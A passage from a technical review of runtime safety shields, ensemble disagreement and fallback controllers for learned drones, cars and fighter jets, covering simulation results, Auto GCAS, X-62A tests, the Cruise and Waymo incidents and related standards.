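The third channel prevented the collisions because the researchers had left it free of faults. On a real road, whatever blinds two channels might also blind the third. Hanselaar and colleagues know of no method for measuring how different channels are, or how much their undiscovered weaknesses overlap. These weaknesses matter more than faults. They cite a study of why automated test cars handed back control, in which 69% of cases came from design limitations exposed by a particular situation and only 14% from faults.

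### How independent is a physics-based checker?

A stopping-distance check uses a completely different method from a learned planner, but both may rely on the same perception system. If they do, the check can catch the planner's mistakes but not an obstacle that perception missed.

In the Safety Shell simulations, the two-channel shell had no collisions when the planners in both channels produced dangerous trajectories but perception was correct. When perception in both channels missed the same object, the vehicle always crashed.

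A checker can bypass learned perception by reading the sensor directly, as the certified-control monitor of Jackson and colleagues does with lidar points. A network's misreading then doesn't affect the checker, but mud on the lidar would still affect both the checker and the network. Separate sensors remove that shared dependence too. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out that sensors with overlapping views provide redundancy but not independence if their subsystems depend on one another. In Mobileye's *True Redundancy* design, a camera channel and a radar-lidar channel therefore each build a full model of the surroundings.

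Even channels with separate sensors can share other inputs. In BMW's example, all three channels use the same estimate of the lane, which comes from the camera, the map and satellite positioning. If that estimate is shifted sideways, all three may place a stopped vehicle outside the car's lane and vote not to brake. They also share the car's measured speed, whose accuracy depends on the estimated wheel diameter. If the speed reads 10% too low, every channel calculates a braking distance 19% too short. Werling and colleagues leave both errors out of the example to keep it simple.

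The fallback also has to use the same road and tyres as the controller it replaces. Werling and colleagues describe a car that responds to a steering failure by braking to a stop. If a slippery road caused the steering failure, it also weakens the braking, and the car may crash even though the monitor detected the failure.

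## Does disagreement give warning before a crash, and does the shield prevent it?

Lee's drone has a fallback that starts when its learned forecasts disagree, and a shield that checks commands against remembered obstacles. In simulated flights the shield prevented most crashes, but the fallback was inactive just before each of the 27 unshielded crashes that Lee traced.

### 180 missions through simulated forests

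After the first controller failed all 60 of its missions, Lee retrained it with DAgger, which uses a teacher much as EnsembleDAgger does. The teacher was a planner that knew the position of every tree and took over when the learner got into trouble. Lee trained six versions, using up to three rounds of practice flights.

All six versions then flew without the teacher in 36 new forests, with trunks spaced 3.5, 5 or 7 metres apart. Each forest had five missions, 180 in all, and each version flew every mission once without the shield and once with it. A mission had three to six waypoints and a time limit, and it ended as a collision if the drone's centre came within 35 centimetres of a trunk.

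The shield limits how fast the drone may approach any point in its 15-second memory. If h is the distance to the point minus 0.55 metres, the limit in metres per second is the smaller of 1.5h and √(6h). One metre from a trunk, the drone may approach at up to 0.68 m/s. It may usually fly no faster than 0.7 m/s in any direction outside the camera's view. If the drone gets within 0.45 metres of a remembered point, the shield backs it up by up to a metre along the path it just flew, then nudges it towards the next waypoint. The shield also nudges the drone if it has made almost no progress for five seconds.

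The next table shows how the missions ended for the version with one round of practice.

| Ending | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 38 (21.1%) | 94 (52.2%) |
| Collision with a tree | 114 (63.3%) | 33 (18.3%) |
| Contact with the ground | 16 (8.9%) | 7 (3.9%) |
| Timeout | 5 (2.8%) | 42 (23.3%) |
| No decision for half a second | 7 (3.9%) | 4 (2.2%) |

With the shield, crashes into trees or the ground fell from 130 missions (72.2%) to 40 (22.2%), while successes rose by 56 and timeouts by 37. The drone completed 68 missions only with the shield and 12 only without it, a difference far too large to be chance. The shield did not necessarily cause the failures in those 12 missions, because the same drone can succeed on one attempt at a mission and fail on the next.

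The shield helped the other five versions about as much. Without it, they succeeded in 11.1 to 15.6% of missions, and it raised their success rates by 30.0 to 34.4 percentage points. They still crashed in 26.1 to 42.8% of shielded missions. For the version in the table, the gain was largest in the densest forests, where successes rose from 4 to 28 out of 60.

In the missions that timed out, the drone flew slowly but still reached a median of 71% of its waypoints. It was restricted by the speed limit for flying outside the camera's view for an average of 25 seconds, compared with 11 seconds in successful missions. A longer time limit might have let some of these missions succeed.

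Lee had revised the shield after trying it on one mission in each forest, which could have inflated the results. The success rate on the other 144 missions was almost the same, at 52.1%, but those missions used the same forests, so they don't show how well the shield would work in new ones.

### No fallback before 27 crashes

The disagreement fallback was enabled in all these flights, yet the unshielded drone crashed in 72.2% of missions. Lee flew 36 of the unshielded missions again with detailed recording, and 27 ended in a crash. The fallback was not active in the last second before any of these crashes. The drone responds slowly, so at the median crash speed of 0.95 m/s it needs about 0.8 metres to stop. A useful fallback would have had to start almost a second before impact and stay active.

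Twenty-seven crashes are too few to rule out a fallback that works occasionally. If the fallback were active before one crash in ten, there would be about a 6% chance of it being inactive before all 27. The result is much less consistent with a fallback that catches half of all crashes. In Lee's test flights with the shield on, the fallback was active in the last second before 3 of 20 crashes.

The fallback did start at other times. It started an average of 0.77 times per mission over the 180 unshielded missions, although Lee had set the threshold to give only about 0.03 false alarms in a typical 39-second mission. These activations occurred in 21% of missions and were short, with a total braking time of about 0.1 seconds per mission. The drone takes 0.24 seconds to begin responding, longer than the average activation lasted, so even an alarm at the right moment might not have prevented a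 crash.

This result is much stronger evidence against Lee's particular alarm than against disagreement as a warning sign in general, because the alarm's threshold may have been too high. Lee planned to measure how well disagreement distinguishes the moments before a collision or near miss from other moments, but has not yet done so. That measurement would not depend on any one threshold.

The first version of the shield used a much lower threshold. It limited the drone to 1 m/s whenever disagreement exceeded a level that the teacher's flights had exceeded only 10% of the time. The limit was active for 18 seconds per mission, and Lee dropped it because it made flights time out. The wide range of thresholds between these two is untested.

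Another possible cause of the low disagreement is the frozen encoder that the five forecasting networks share, since it can give all of them similar features for unfamiliar and familiar scenes. But the test forests came from the same generator as the training forests, with no wind, moving obstacles or change in appearance, so the trees may have looked like those in training. In that case, low disagreement was the correct output.

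A more likely cause is the controller, the part of the system that turns forecasts into commands. The ensemble has five forecasters but only one controller. On recorded flights, even after the retraining, the controller still mostly repeated its previous command and did not respond to the camera image. It hardly uses the forecasts, so even five accurate forecasts of an approaching tree would be of little help.

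Disagreement between several complete controllers might therefore have been more informative. Lee had six versions available but flew them one at a time. Without the shield, two of them succeeded on 38 and 28 missions, with only 12 missions in common. Some of that difference is due to chance. Most of the versions had also learned to copy either the last command or the drone's current velocity, so they might have agreed even when the drone was about to hit a tree.

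### Crashes while the shield was flying

The first version of the shield caused crashes of its own. Lee tested it on 36 missions, then made several changes and flew the same missions again.

| Result in 36 missions | No shield | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| Crashes | 27 | 11 | 9 |
| Crashes while the shield was flying | – | 10 | 7 |
| Timeouts | 0 | 12 | 7 |

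The first version didn't apply its own speed limits when it backed away from an obstacle. The camera faces forward, so the drone often reversed into something outside the camera's view. Four of the drone's ten collisions with trees were with trees behind the camera, and four were with trees beside it.

The second version backs up at 0.3 m/s instead of 0.5 and applies the same limits to its own commands as to the learned controller's. Only one of its seven collisions with trees was outside the camera's view. Lee also removed the speed limit tied to disagreement in this version, so the test does not show how much each change helped.

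The remaining collisions were mostly with trees in plain view. The shield checks where the drone will be in 0.4 seconds. This covers the 0.24 seconds before the drone starts to respond, but not the further half second or so it takes to approach the new velocity. The nudge towards the next waypoint can also push the drone towards a tree.

The two ground contacts had a similar cause. The shield starts pushing the drone up when it falls below 0.8 metres, and 0.3 metres counts as ground contact. At the recorded descent speeds of around 3 m/s, the drone covers that half metre in 0.17 seconds, before it can respond.

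These failures matter for any switching shield because the usual safety proof holds only if the backup can keep the machine safe. Lee's recovery manoeuvres have not been proven to do this, and the shield used them when the drone was already too close to something.

It is also unclear how much the learned controller contributed to the successes. The six shielded versions were trained differently, but all succeeded in 42.8% to 52.2% of missions. The shield also nudged the drone towards a waypoint about twice per mission. Lee proposes testing the shield with a simple controller that flies straight at the next waypoint. If the simple controller did equally well, the learned one would be adding nothing.

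### SafetyNet and the cost of intervening

An earlier test on simulated roads, *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), found an even larger reduction in collisions. It used a driving planner trained on 300 hours of human driving in Palo Alto and San Francisco. A rule-based shield checks whether each planned path is physically possible, obeys traffic rules and keeps clear of the predicted positions of other road users. If a path fails, the car takes the most similar acceptable path from a set of standard manoeuvres, which include keeping a distance and stopping in an emergency.

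| Events per 1,000 simulated miles | Planner alone | With the shield | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 91.5 | 4.6 | −95% |
| Close calls | 74.5 | 45.0 | −40% |
| Uncomfortable braking | 312.8 | 24.2 | −92% |
| Passive driving | 213.9 | 277.0 | +29.5% |

Driving counted as passive when the car was behind the recorded human driver's position and more than 5 m/s slower. Vitelli and colleagues accept passive driving as a necessary trade-off. Uncomfortable braking fell because the learned planner gave a rough ride and the shield often replaced its plan with a smoother one. This result is more surprising, since a shield that can trigger emergency stops might be expected to make the ride rougher.

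Collisions were also rare when Vitelli and colleagues used the shield with planners that were trained on less than 50 hours of driving and performed badly without it. As with Lee's drone, much of the protection came from the shield rather than better training.

The shield did not prevent every failure. In one, the car was close to the line between lanes when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and no available path left a comfortable gap. The shield did not limit how close the car could get to lane boundaries, and it did not fully allow for errors in the predicted movements of other road users.

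The system then drove more than 150 miles in San Francisco with human safety drivers on board. The shield's path replaced the planner's for about 7.9% of the driving time. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, 150 miles of driving would average 0.7 collisions, so the road test was far too short to confirm the simulated result.

A shield's effect on task success depends partly on whether a collision ends the task. A collision ends the task for Lee's drone, so preventing collisions made more successes possible. When a robot can hit something and carry on, preventing collisions does less to help it finish. In *SAGE* (2026), a barrier-function filter for robots carrying a load together cut the number of time steps with a collision from 127.5 to 1.9 per thousand, but the success rate fell from 67.3% to 59.3%. A new training method raised the success rate to 71.0% with the filter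 still on, so at least some of the drop came from controllers that had not learned to work with the filter.

The loss of task success was smaller in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), which tested a shield on a robot whose learned controller turns images and instructions into movements. With the shield, collisions fell from 65.6% of runs to 27.3%, while task success fell from 62.9% to 61.4%. This drop in success could be chance, but the test could not rule out a loss of more than 3 percentage points. The share of runs that succeeded without a collision rose from 29.4% to 50.4%. More than half of the successful runs without the shield involved a collision, so the success rate alone can be misleading.

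### When the shields disagree

Shields in an ensemble can also disagree with each other. Tabbara and colleagues trained five reachability filters with the same method but different random starting values. Each filter has its own value function and learned backup controller, but a single hand-written controller proposes all the commands.

In their simulation, a car has to overtake a vehicle ahead while another comes towards it. The hand-written controller drives forward without trying to avoid either vehicle. A violation means hitting a vehicle or leaving the road. The table gives the results of 50 runs per configuration. The last column shows how much each filter subtracts from its predicted margin, an amount set by conformal prediction. A larger number means a more cautious filter.

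| Configuration | Violations | Success | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46% | 54% | – |
| Filter 1 | 8% | 92% | 1.61 |
| Filter 2 | 22% | 78% | 2.37 |
| Filter 3 | 2% | 98% | 0.87 |
| Filter 4 | 4% | 96% | 1.04 |
| Filter 5 | 6% | 94% | 1.16 |
| Ensemble, choosing a backup at every step | 4% | 96% | – |
| Ensemble, keeping its first choice | 6% | 94% | – |

The ensemble overrides the hand-written controller only if all five filters predict danger. It then uses the backup controller of whichever filter predicts the largest margin. It can choose again at every step or keep the same backup until the danger has passed.

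The most cautious filter had the most violations. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that it handed control to its backup controller too early, in states that were rare in the backup's training. Extra caution helps only if the backup can handle the additional states.

The ensemble had a lower violation rate than the filters' average of 8%, but not lower than the best filter's. The ensemble and filter 3 differed by one run out of 50, which is too small a difference to rank them. An ensemble is still useful here because engineers may not know in advance which filter is best. With only filters 1 and 2, however, the ensemble had a 12% violation rate, compared with 8% for filter 1 alone.

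Requiring all five filters to predict danger is a lenient rule, since one filter that overestimates the safety margin is enough to let a command through. The Safety Shell in the previous section instead lets any channel rule out a path. After correction, each filter has at most a 6% chance of overestimating the margin. If the five filters' errors were independent, the chance that at least one overestimates it could reach about 27%. Not every overestimate is dangerous, but the 6% limit does not apply to the ensemble's choice, so the complete system needs its own test.

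Tabbara and colleagues use the differences between filters only to choose a backup. They don't treat large differences as a warning, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether disagreement between shields predicts a crash.

### Selecting a controller instead of averaging

When the controllers themselves differ, a system can average their commands or pick one. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these options using the driving simulator CARLA. They trained 15 neural networks to steer from camera images, then trained a monitor to predict how likely each network was to break a safety rule in a given context, such as rain at sunset near a junction with a car close ahead.

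During driving, the monitor picks the network with the lowest predicted risk. If even that risk is too high, a slow fail-safe controller takes over. The monitor does not use disagreement, which would be a poor signal for networks trained to specialise.

One task was to stay in lane, and a harder one also required the car to avoid vehicles and pedestrians. The results depended on what the networks had learned:

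- **Specialists that together covered all the test conditions.** Averaging broke the safety rule in more than half of the lane-keeping runs and almost 90% of the harder ones. Selection improved the share of safe runs by around 30%, even without the fail-safe controller.
- **Specialists that left some conditions uncovered.** Without the fail-safe controller, every method broke the rule in more than half the runs. A mixture of experts was slightly better than selection at lane keeping and equally good at the harder task.
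- **Networks trained on all conditions.** Averaging was slightly better than selection at lane keeping. At the harder task, selection did better once the networks had received more training.

Averaging works when all the networks are reasonably good in every situation, because their small errors partly cancel. It fails when most of them perform badly in a situation and outweigh the one that performs well. Selecting one network requires a monitor that identifies the situation correctly. The simulator used 14 weather presets, but a real car would have to identify the weather from its sensors.

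Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also measured how often the monitor switched to the fail-safe controller unnecessarily. With the specialists that covered all conditions, up to 80% of lane-keeping runs and 70% of the harder runs were safe, but only when a 30% rate of unnecessary switches was allowed. At a given confidence threshold, a monitor with 15 networks to choose from made fewer unnecessary switches than a monitor with one. A larger set of controllers can therefore reduce unnecessary switches even if it hardly improves the best controller.

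The monitor's statistical guarantee is only that, after enough training runs, its choices approach the best that a monitor of the same mathematical form could make. If every network performs badly in a given context, the best choice among them is still bad, and safety depends on the fail-safe controller.

### Testing the shield and disagreement separately

Researchers would have to test a vehicle with neither protection, with only the disagreement fallback, with only the shield, and with both to find out what each contributes. Lee flew the drone with the fallback alone and with both, so the comparison shows only what the shield adds to the fallback. Lee also planned flights with neither protection and with several disagreement thresholds, but has not carried them out.

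Some simulations partly separate the effect of disagreement from that of the shield. Seo and colleagues tested a latent safety filter with and without disagreement. Zhong and colleagues tested their shield and their learned ranking separately, but the ranking scored progress and risk as well as uncertainty.

On real robots, several recent tests compare different shields:

- *Layered Safety* (2026) describes experiments in which people rolled up to three balls at a four-legged robot. A filter that combined long-term planning with fast reactions succeeded more often than either part alone. The fast part failed when it asked the robot to move faster than it could.
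- *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) compares six filters on a humanoid robot, before and after further training on real data. After that training, all six made the robot better at avoiding obstacles than it was with no filter.
- *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) combines several navigation controllers with several filters on a real robot, with ten trials per combination in each scene. A combination that fails 20% of the time would still have about an 11% chance of passing all ten.

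Adding disagreement as a separate factor would take many more trials. Lee calculates that reliably detecting a rise in success from 60% to 70% takes about 356 missions per configuration, or more than 1,400 for all four. If a real drone crashed about as often as the drones in the simulated forests, it would crash hundreds of times during those missions.

Lee has not yet tested whether disagreement among the experts can predict collisions and near misses one second ahead in unfamiliar simulated conditions. The system must pass this test, with an AUROC of at least 75%, and others before real flights begin. Lee plans to start those flights in a netted arena and add foam obstacles later.

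## How have fallbacks performed in aircraft and on roads?

Auto GCAS, which has flown on F-16 fighters since 2014, has the longest service record of any shield. It protects human pilots, but it works much like the switching shields described earlier.

### When Auto GCAS takes over

Auto GCAS uses the jet's position and speed, a model of its performance and a digital terrain map to predict the path the jet would follow if it started a recovery now. On the F-16, the jet always recovers by rolling until its wings are level, then pulling up at 5 g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system starts the recovery when the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, and ends it as soon as the jet is sure to clear the ground.

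Suppose a jet is diving at 45 degrees at 200 m/s (about 390 knots). If the roll takes one second, the jet loses 141 metres of height before the pull begins. Gravity offsets about 1 g of the 5 g pull, and the other 4 g bend the path upwards into an arc with a radius of v²/(4g), or 1,020 metres. The jet loses another 299 metres before it is level. The recovery therefore takes about 440 metres of height, plus the buffer.

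Starting earlier would leave more room for error, but fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers scored each recovery by its "time available", which is zero if the jet would just scrape the ground. They used the results to choose a limit of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so if Auto GCAS takes over with less time remaining, it does not count as a nuisance. In the example, the jet descends 212 metres in 1.5 seconds, so without the buffer, the system can take over anywhere between about 440 and 650 metres above the ground safely and without being a nuisance.

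The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions". It makes sense to put collisions last because pilots can switch the system off and lose all its protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch it off. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

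The "do no harm" requirement covers faults in the shield's inputs. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS might roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore monitors the systems it depends on and does not activate if one of them has failed. This leaves the pilot unprotected, which is acceptable only because a pilot can normally fly without the shield. A driverless car has no human driver to take over if its shield switches off.

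The May 2016 rescue described in the first section shows why the system has to act and not just warn. The student was unconscious and could not respond to the cockpit warnings or the instructor's radio calls. Auto GCAS took over around the time of the instructor's third call.

### How many pilots has it saved?

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, which appears to be the most recent official count. An older count from the laboratory was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest confirmed save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a higher total of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, but this is the company's own figure for a system it helped develop.

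These totals exclude crashes the system failed to prevent and recoveries it started needlessly, so they don't give a success rate. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such deaths. The Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system, according to *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Air Education and Training Command, 2026).

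### Learned pilots on the X-62A

Learned controllers have flown a real fighter jet protected by a different shield. The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight control software. In 2022, engineers gave it the computing power to run machine-learning pilots but kept a protection system from the 1990s. The Air Current reports that this system monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

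This is a switching shield with a human as the final backup. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that it can be "disconcerting" when the shield trips, because the situation still seems to be getting worse at first. He also said every test was officially "low risk", meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight, even though "completely unproven robots" were flying.

In 2023, learned pilots flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which covers that distance in 1.1 seconds. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Re-verifying a learned pilot after every change would have been impractical, but the safety trips do not depend on how the learned pilot works, so the team could leave them unchanged.

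The programme shows that a rule-based shield can make it practical to test learned pilots in a real jet. It provides much less evidence about how rarely the shield and learned pilot together fail. If each flight had a 13% chance of ending in a crash, there would be about a 5% chance of completing 21 flights without one. A trained test pilot in the cockpit is also a far more capable backup than most unmanned machines have.

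More recent tests have given the learned pilot harder tasks. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that in April 2026 an AI agent flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. A parallel programme tested what the Air Force Test Center calls enhanced safety rules, meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. AVweb reports no results for those rules.

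### A barrier function in a real fighter

A safety trip ends the experiment, which is a nuisance if the jet has to manoeuvre close to its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler shield on the X-62A. It blends the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−βh), with λ = 1 if h is zero or less

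Here h is the smallest safety margin the jet would have if the backup manoeuvre began now, and β sets how early the shield starts to intervene. If β is 0.01 per metre, the backup has 5% of the weight at a margin of 300 metres, half at about 70 metres and all of it at zero.

Unlike the weighted average of experts discussed earlier, this blend raises the backup's weight to 100% at the edge of the safe set, giving it full control. The shield also doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem or calculate how h changes with each variable, so it can use a model with eight variables.

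The backup is a level 180-degree turn. At speed v and bank angle φ, the turning radius is v²/(g tan φ). At 200 m/s and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, the crew feels 2 g and the half turn takes 37 seconds. A jet flying straight at a virtual fence would have to start turning at least that far before it. The shield has to predict more than half a minute of flight, much further ahead than a car's shield, because an aircraft cannot brake to a stop in the air.

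The team flew 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024. They set limits on altitude, position and g-force, and the pilot tried to break them. In one test, the shield kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly above and below that range. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 scenarios as successes and believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

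To keep the g-force between 0.2 and 4 g, the shield clamped the command to that range. In the model, the aircraft's response never overshoots the command, so clamping guarantees that the limit holds. The real jet exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. This did no harm in the test, but the same kind of mismatch between model and machine affected the stopping proof for Lee's drone on a larger scale. If the limit had been the strength of a wing, the designers would have needed to clamp the command below it.

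A human flew the aircraft in all these tests. The shield would treat a learned pilot's commands the same way, but a learned pilot may push against the limits in ways no test pilot thought of. The evidence for barrier functions around learned pilots comes from simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a barrier-function shield around a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, using a detailed model of the X-62A based on flight data. In the test scenario, the jet was sent towards another aircraft and the shield had to make it evade.

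In a real flight of this kind, engineers would want several protections besides the shield. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out requirements for a hypothetical test in which a neural network flies an aircraft into formation with another. The shield would provide collision avoidance and a geofence, and a human safety pilot could take over at any time. The aircraft would fly only in clear weather and within an altitude range that rules out hitting the ground. Engineers would also test the shield with a scripted controller, so that they could trigger it deliberately instead of waiting for the network to make a mistake.

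### Waymo's validation layer

On roads, the companies that run learned drivers publish little about their shields, and the claims below are their own. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that a separate safety system on board each car checks every trajectory the learned driver proposes against "hard physics-based constraints" and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer "non-negotiable" and argues that a single network from camera pixels to steering would be too hard to understand.

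This layer resembles the shields in earlier sections, but Waymo describes it as AI-based and says it uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Present methods can prove a stopping-distance formula correct, but not a learned judgement about whether a path "risks a collision". The layer may contain a simple core that enforces the physical limits whatever the learned parts output, and that core could have a proof like those described earlier. If the learned parts can overrule the core or give it wrong information, the layer is closer to a second learned judgement than to a guarantee. In its description, Waymo does not say which is the case, or what the car does after the layer rejects a path.

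Waymo says its safety data show that its cars already make roads safer. Those data measure the whole system, including the learned driver, the maps and three kinds of sensor, so they can't show how many crashes the validation layer prevented. A count of the trajectories that layer rejected, with the share that led to a crash in simulation, would be much more informative.

Waymo does not mention disagreement between experts as a trigger. It has been moving from many specialised models to fewer, larger ones, which would leave fewer separate outputs to compare. It uses another model, the Waymo Critic, to find bad driving in simulation and road recordings. The Critic helps engineers improve the driver, whereas the validation layer has to act during the trip.

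### NVIDIA's two stacks

The production driving system NVIDIA designed for carmakers uses two complete software stacks, an end-to-end learned model and a classical stack of separate, more traceable modules. In his CES keynote in January 2026, chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" chooses between them. The evaluator gives control to the learned stack when it is confident that the stack can handle the situation safely, and to the classical stack otherwise.

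Huang describes a choice based on confidence, but doesn't explain how the evaluator measures it or whether a large gap between the two proposed trajectories makes a handover more likely. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says only that the company pairs its Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks", and mentions neither an arbiter nor disagreement. NVIDIA has therefore not made public whether disagreement between the stacks triggers anything.

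It is also unclear whether the classical checks apply to every path or only when the evaluator is uncertain. The phrase "independent safety checks" suggests every path, but it is too vague to rely on. If the checks ran only when the evaluator was uncertain, they would miss a dangerous path that the learned stack proposed with high confidence, as would the conditional shield described earlier.

Disagreement would also be hard to use as a signal here, because two stacks built so differently will often choose different safe paths. An arbiter that switched to the classical stack at every disagreement would use it for most of the driving.

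### A pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped on top of her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at less than 8 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

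The pull-over was the fallback. In the recall report it filed with the US road safety regulator that November, Cruise explained that the car's collision detection software had mistaken the impact for a side impact, after which it was designed to move the car out of traffic. After a frontal collision with a person, the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay still in such cases.

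The engineering firm Exponent, which investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the pedestrian's legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras. The car did not recognise them as part of a person. Its fallback therefore relied on an incorrect model of its surroundings, and a shield that checked the pull-over against the same model would have approved it.

Any backup controller that moves the machine has this weakness. The safety proofs in earlier sections assume that the backup is safe starting from the state in which it takes over. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor collision, and engineers may well have tested it thousands of times in that situation. It was dangerous here because one classification error triggered it in the wrong emergency. Lee's first drone shield failed in a similar way when it backed into trees that its camera couldn't see.

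Staying put after the collision would have been right in this case, but stopping after every bump would be dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. Moving should require more evidence than stopping. After an impact, a car should move only if it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or beside it. Otherwise, it should wait for a human to look.

### Robotaxis waiting at dark signals

On 20 December 2025, a power cut blacked out about a third of San Francisco, including traffic signals. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there waiting for a human, which added to the traffic jams.

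Three days later, Waymo said that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that its choice is safe. The power cut caused a sudden rise in these requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting too long for an answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

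Each request was reasonable, so tests of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the fault. The cars shared a limited pool of human helpers, and the power cut made many cars need help at once. If 1,000 cars each sent one request an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, nine people could keep up. If each car sent ten requests an hour, keeping up would take 84 people, and a staff of 20 would fall behind by 7,600 requests every hour.

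This is a common-cause failure of the fallback rather than the sensors. Engineers usually assess redundant systems by calculating how often two parts of one car fail together. For a fleet, they also have to estimate how many cars will need the same fallback at once. A handover triggered by disagreement could have this problem too, because the unfamiliar conditions that make one car's experts disagree, such as smoke or a flood, are likely to affect every car in the area.

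Cruise's car did much more harm by moving when it should have stayed still than Waymo's cars did by staying still when they should have moved. That is a good reason to make waiting the default. But cars that block a junction can hold up an ambulance, so the fallback also needs a time limit on waiting and a safe way to clear the road.

### What the rules require

The main standard for aircraft is ASTM F3269, which is voluntary and was first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. It describes how to put a complex function, such as a learned pilot, inside a runtime assurance system. Most of what engineers must prove concerns the shield, so the standard offers a possible route to certification for controllers they cannot verify in the usual way.

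The standard allows several backup controllers, for example one each for terrain, other aircraft and no-fly zones. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aircraft may be about to break two of these limits at once, and that how best to design multiple recoveries is still a research question. An aircraft with a sound monitor and a sound recovery for each hazard may still lack a good response when escaping one hazard leads into another.

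IEEE 2846, the standard on assumptions about other road users, is also voluntary. It leaves the numerical values to developers or regulators and does not specify what the car should do when its experts disagree.

In August 2026, China announced its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Level 4 cars drive themselves within a defined area without human help. According to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026), an automated car must drive at least as safely as a qualified, attentive human. A Level 3 car must monitor whether its driver can take over. If the driver does not respond to a request to do so, the car must carry out a "minimum-risk maneuver", a predefined sequence that brings it to the safest possible state.

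UN Regulation 157, which has covered Level 3 driving since 2021, contains a similar duty and normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the minimum risk manoeuvre begins. A car at 60 km/h travels 167 metres in that time. The automated system has to keep driving safely throughout, so it still needs a shield that can act within a fraction of a second.

As China Daily describes them, the Chinese requirements concern what the car must achieve, so a manufacturer could try to meet them with a physics-based shield, a vote between channels or a second learned model. The manufacturer must also decide what counts as the "safest possible state", which is the hardest judgement. Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian while trying to reach a safer place, so regulators will need to test whether a car can detect when its predefined manoeuvre is wrong.
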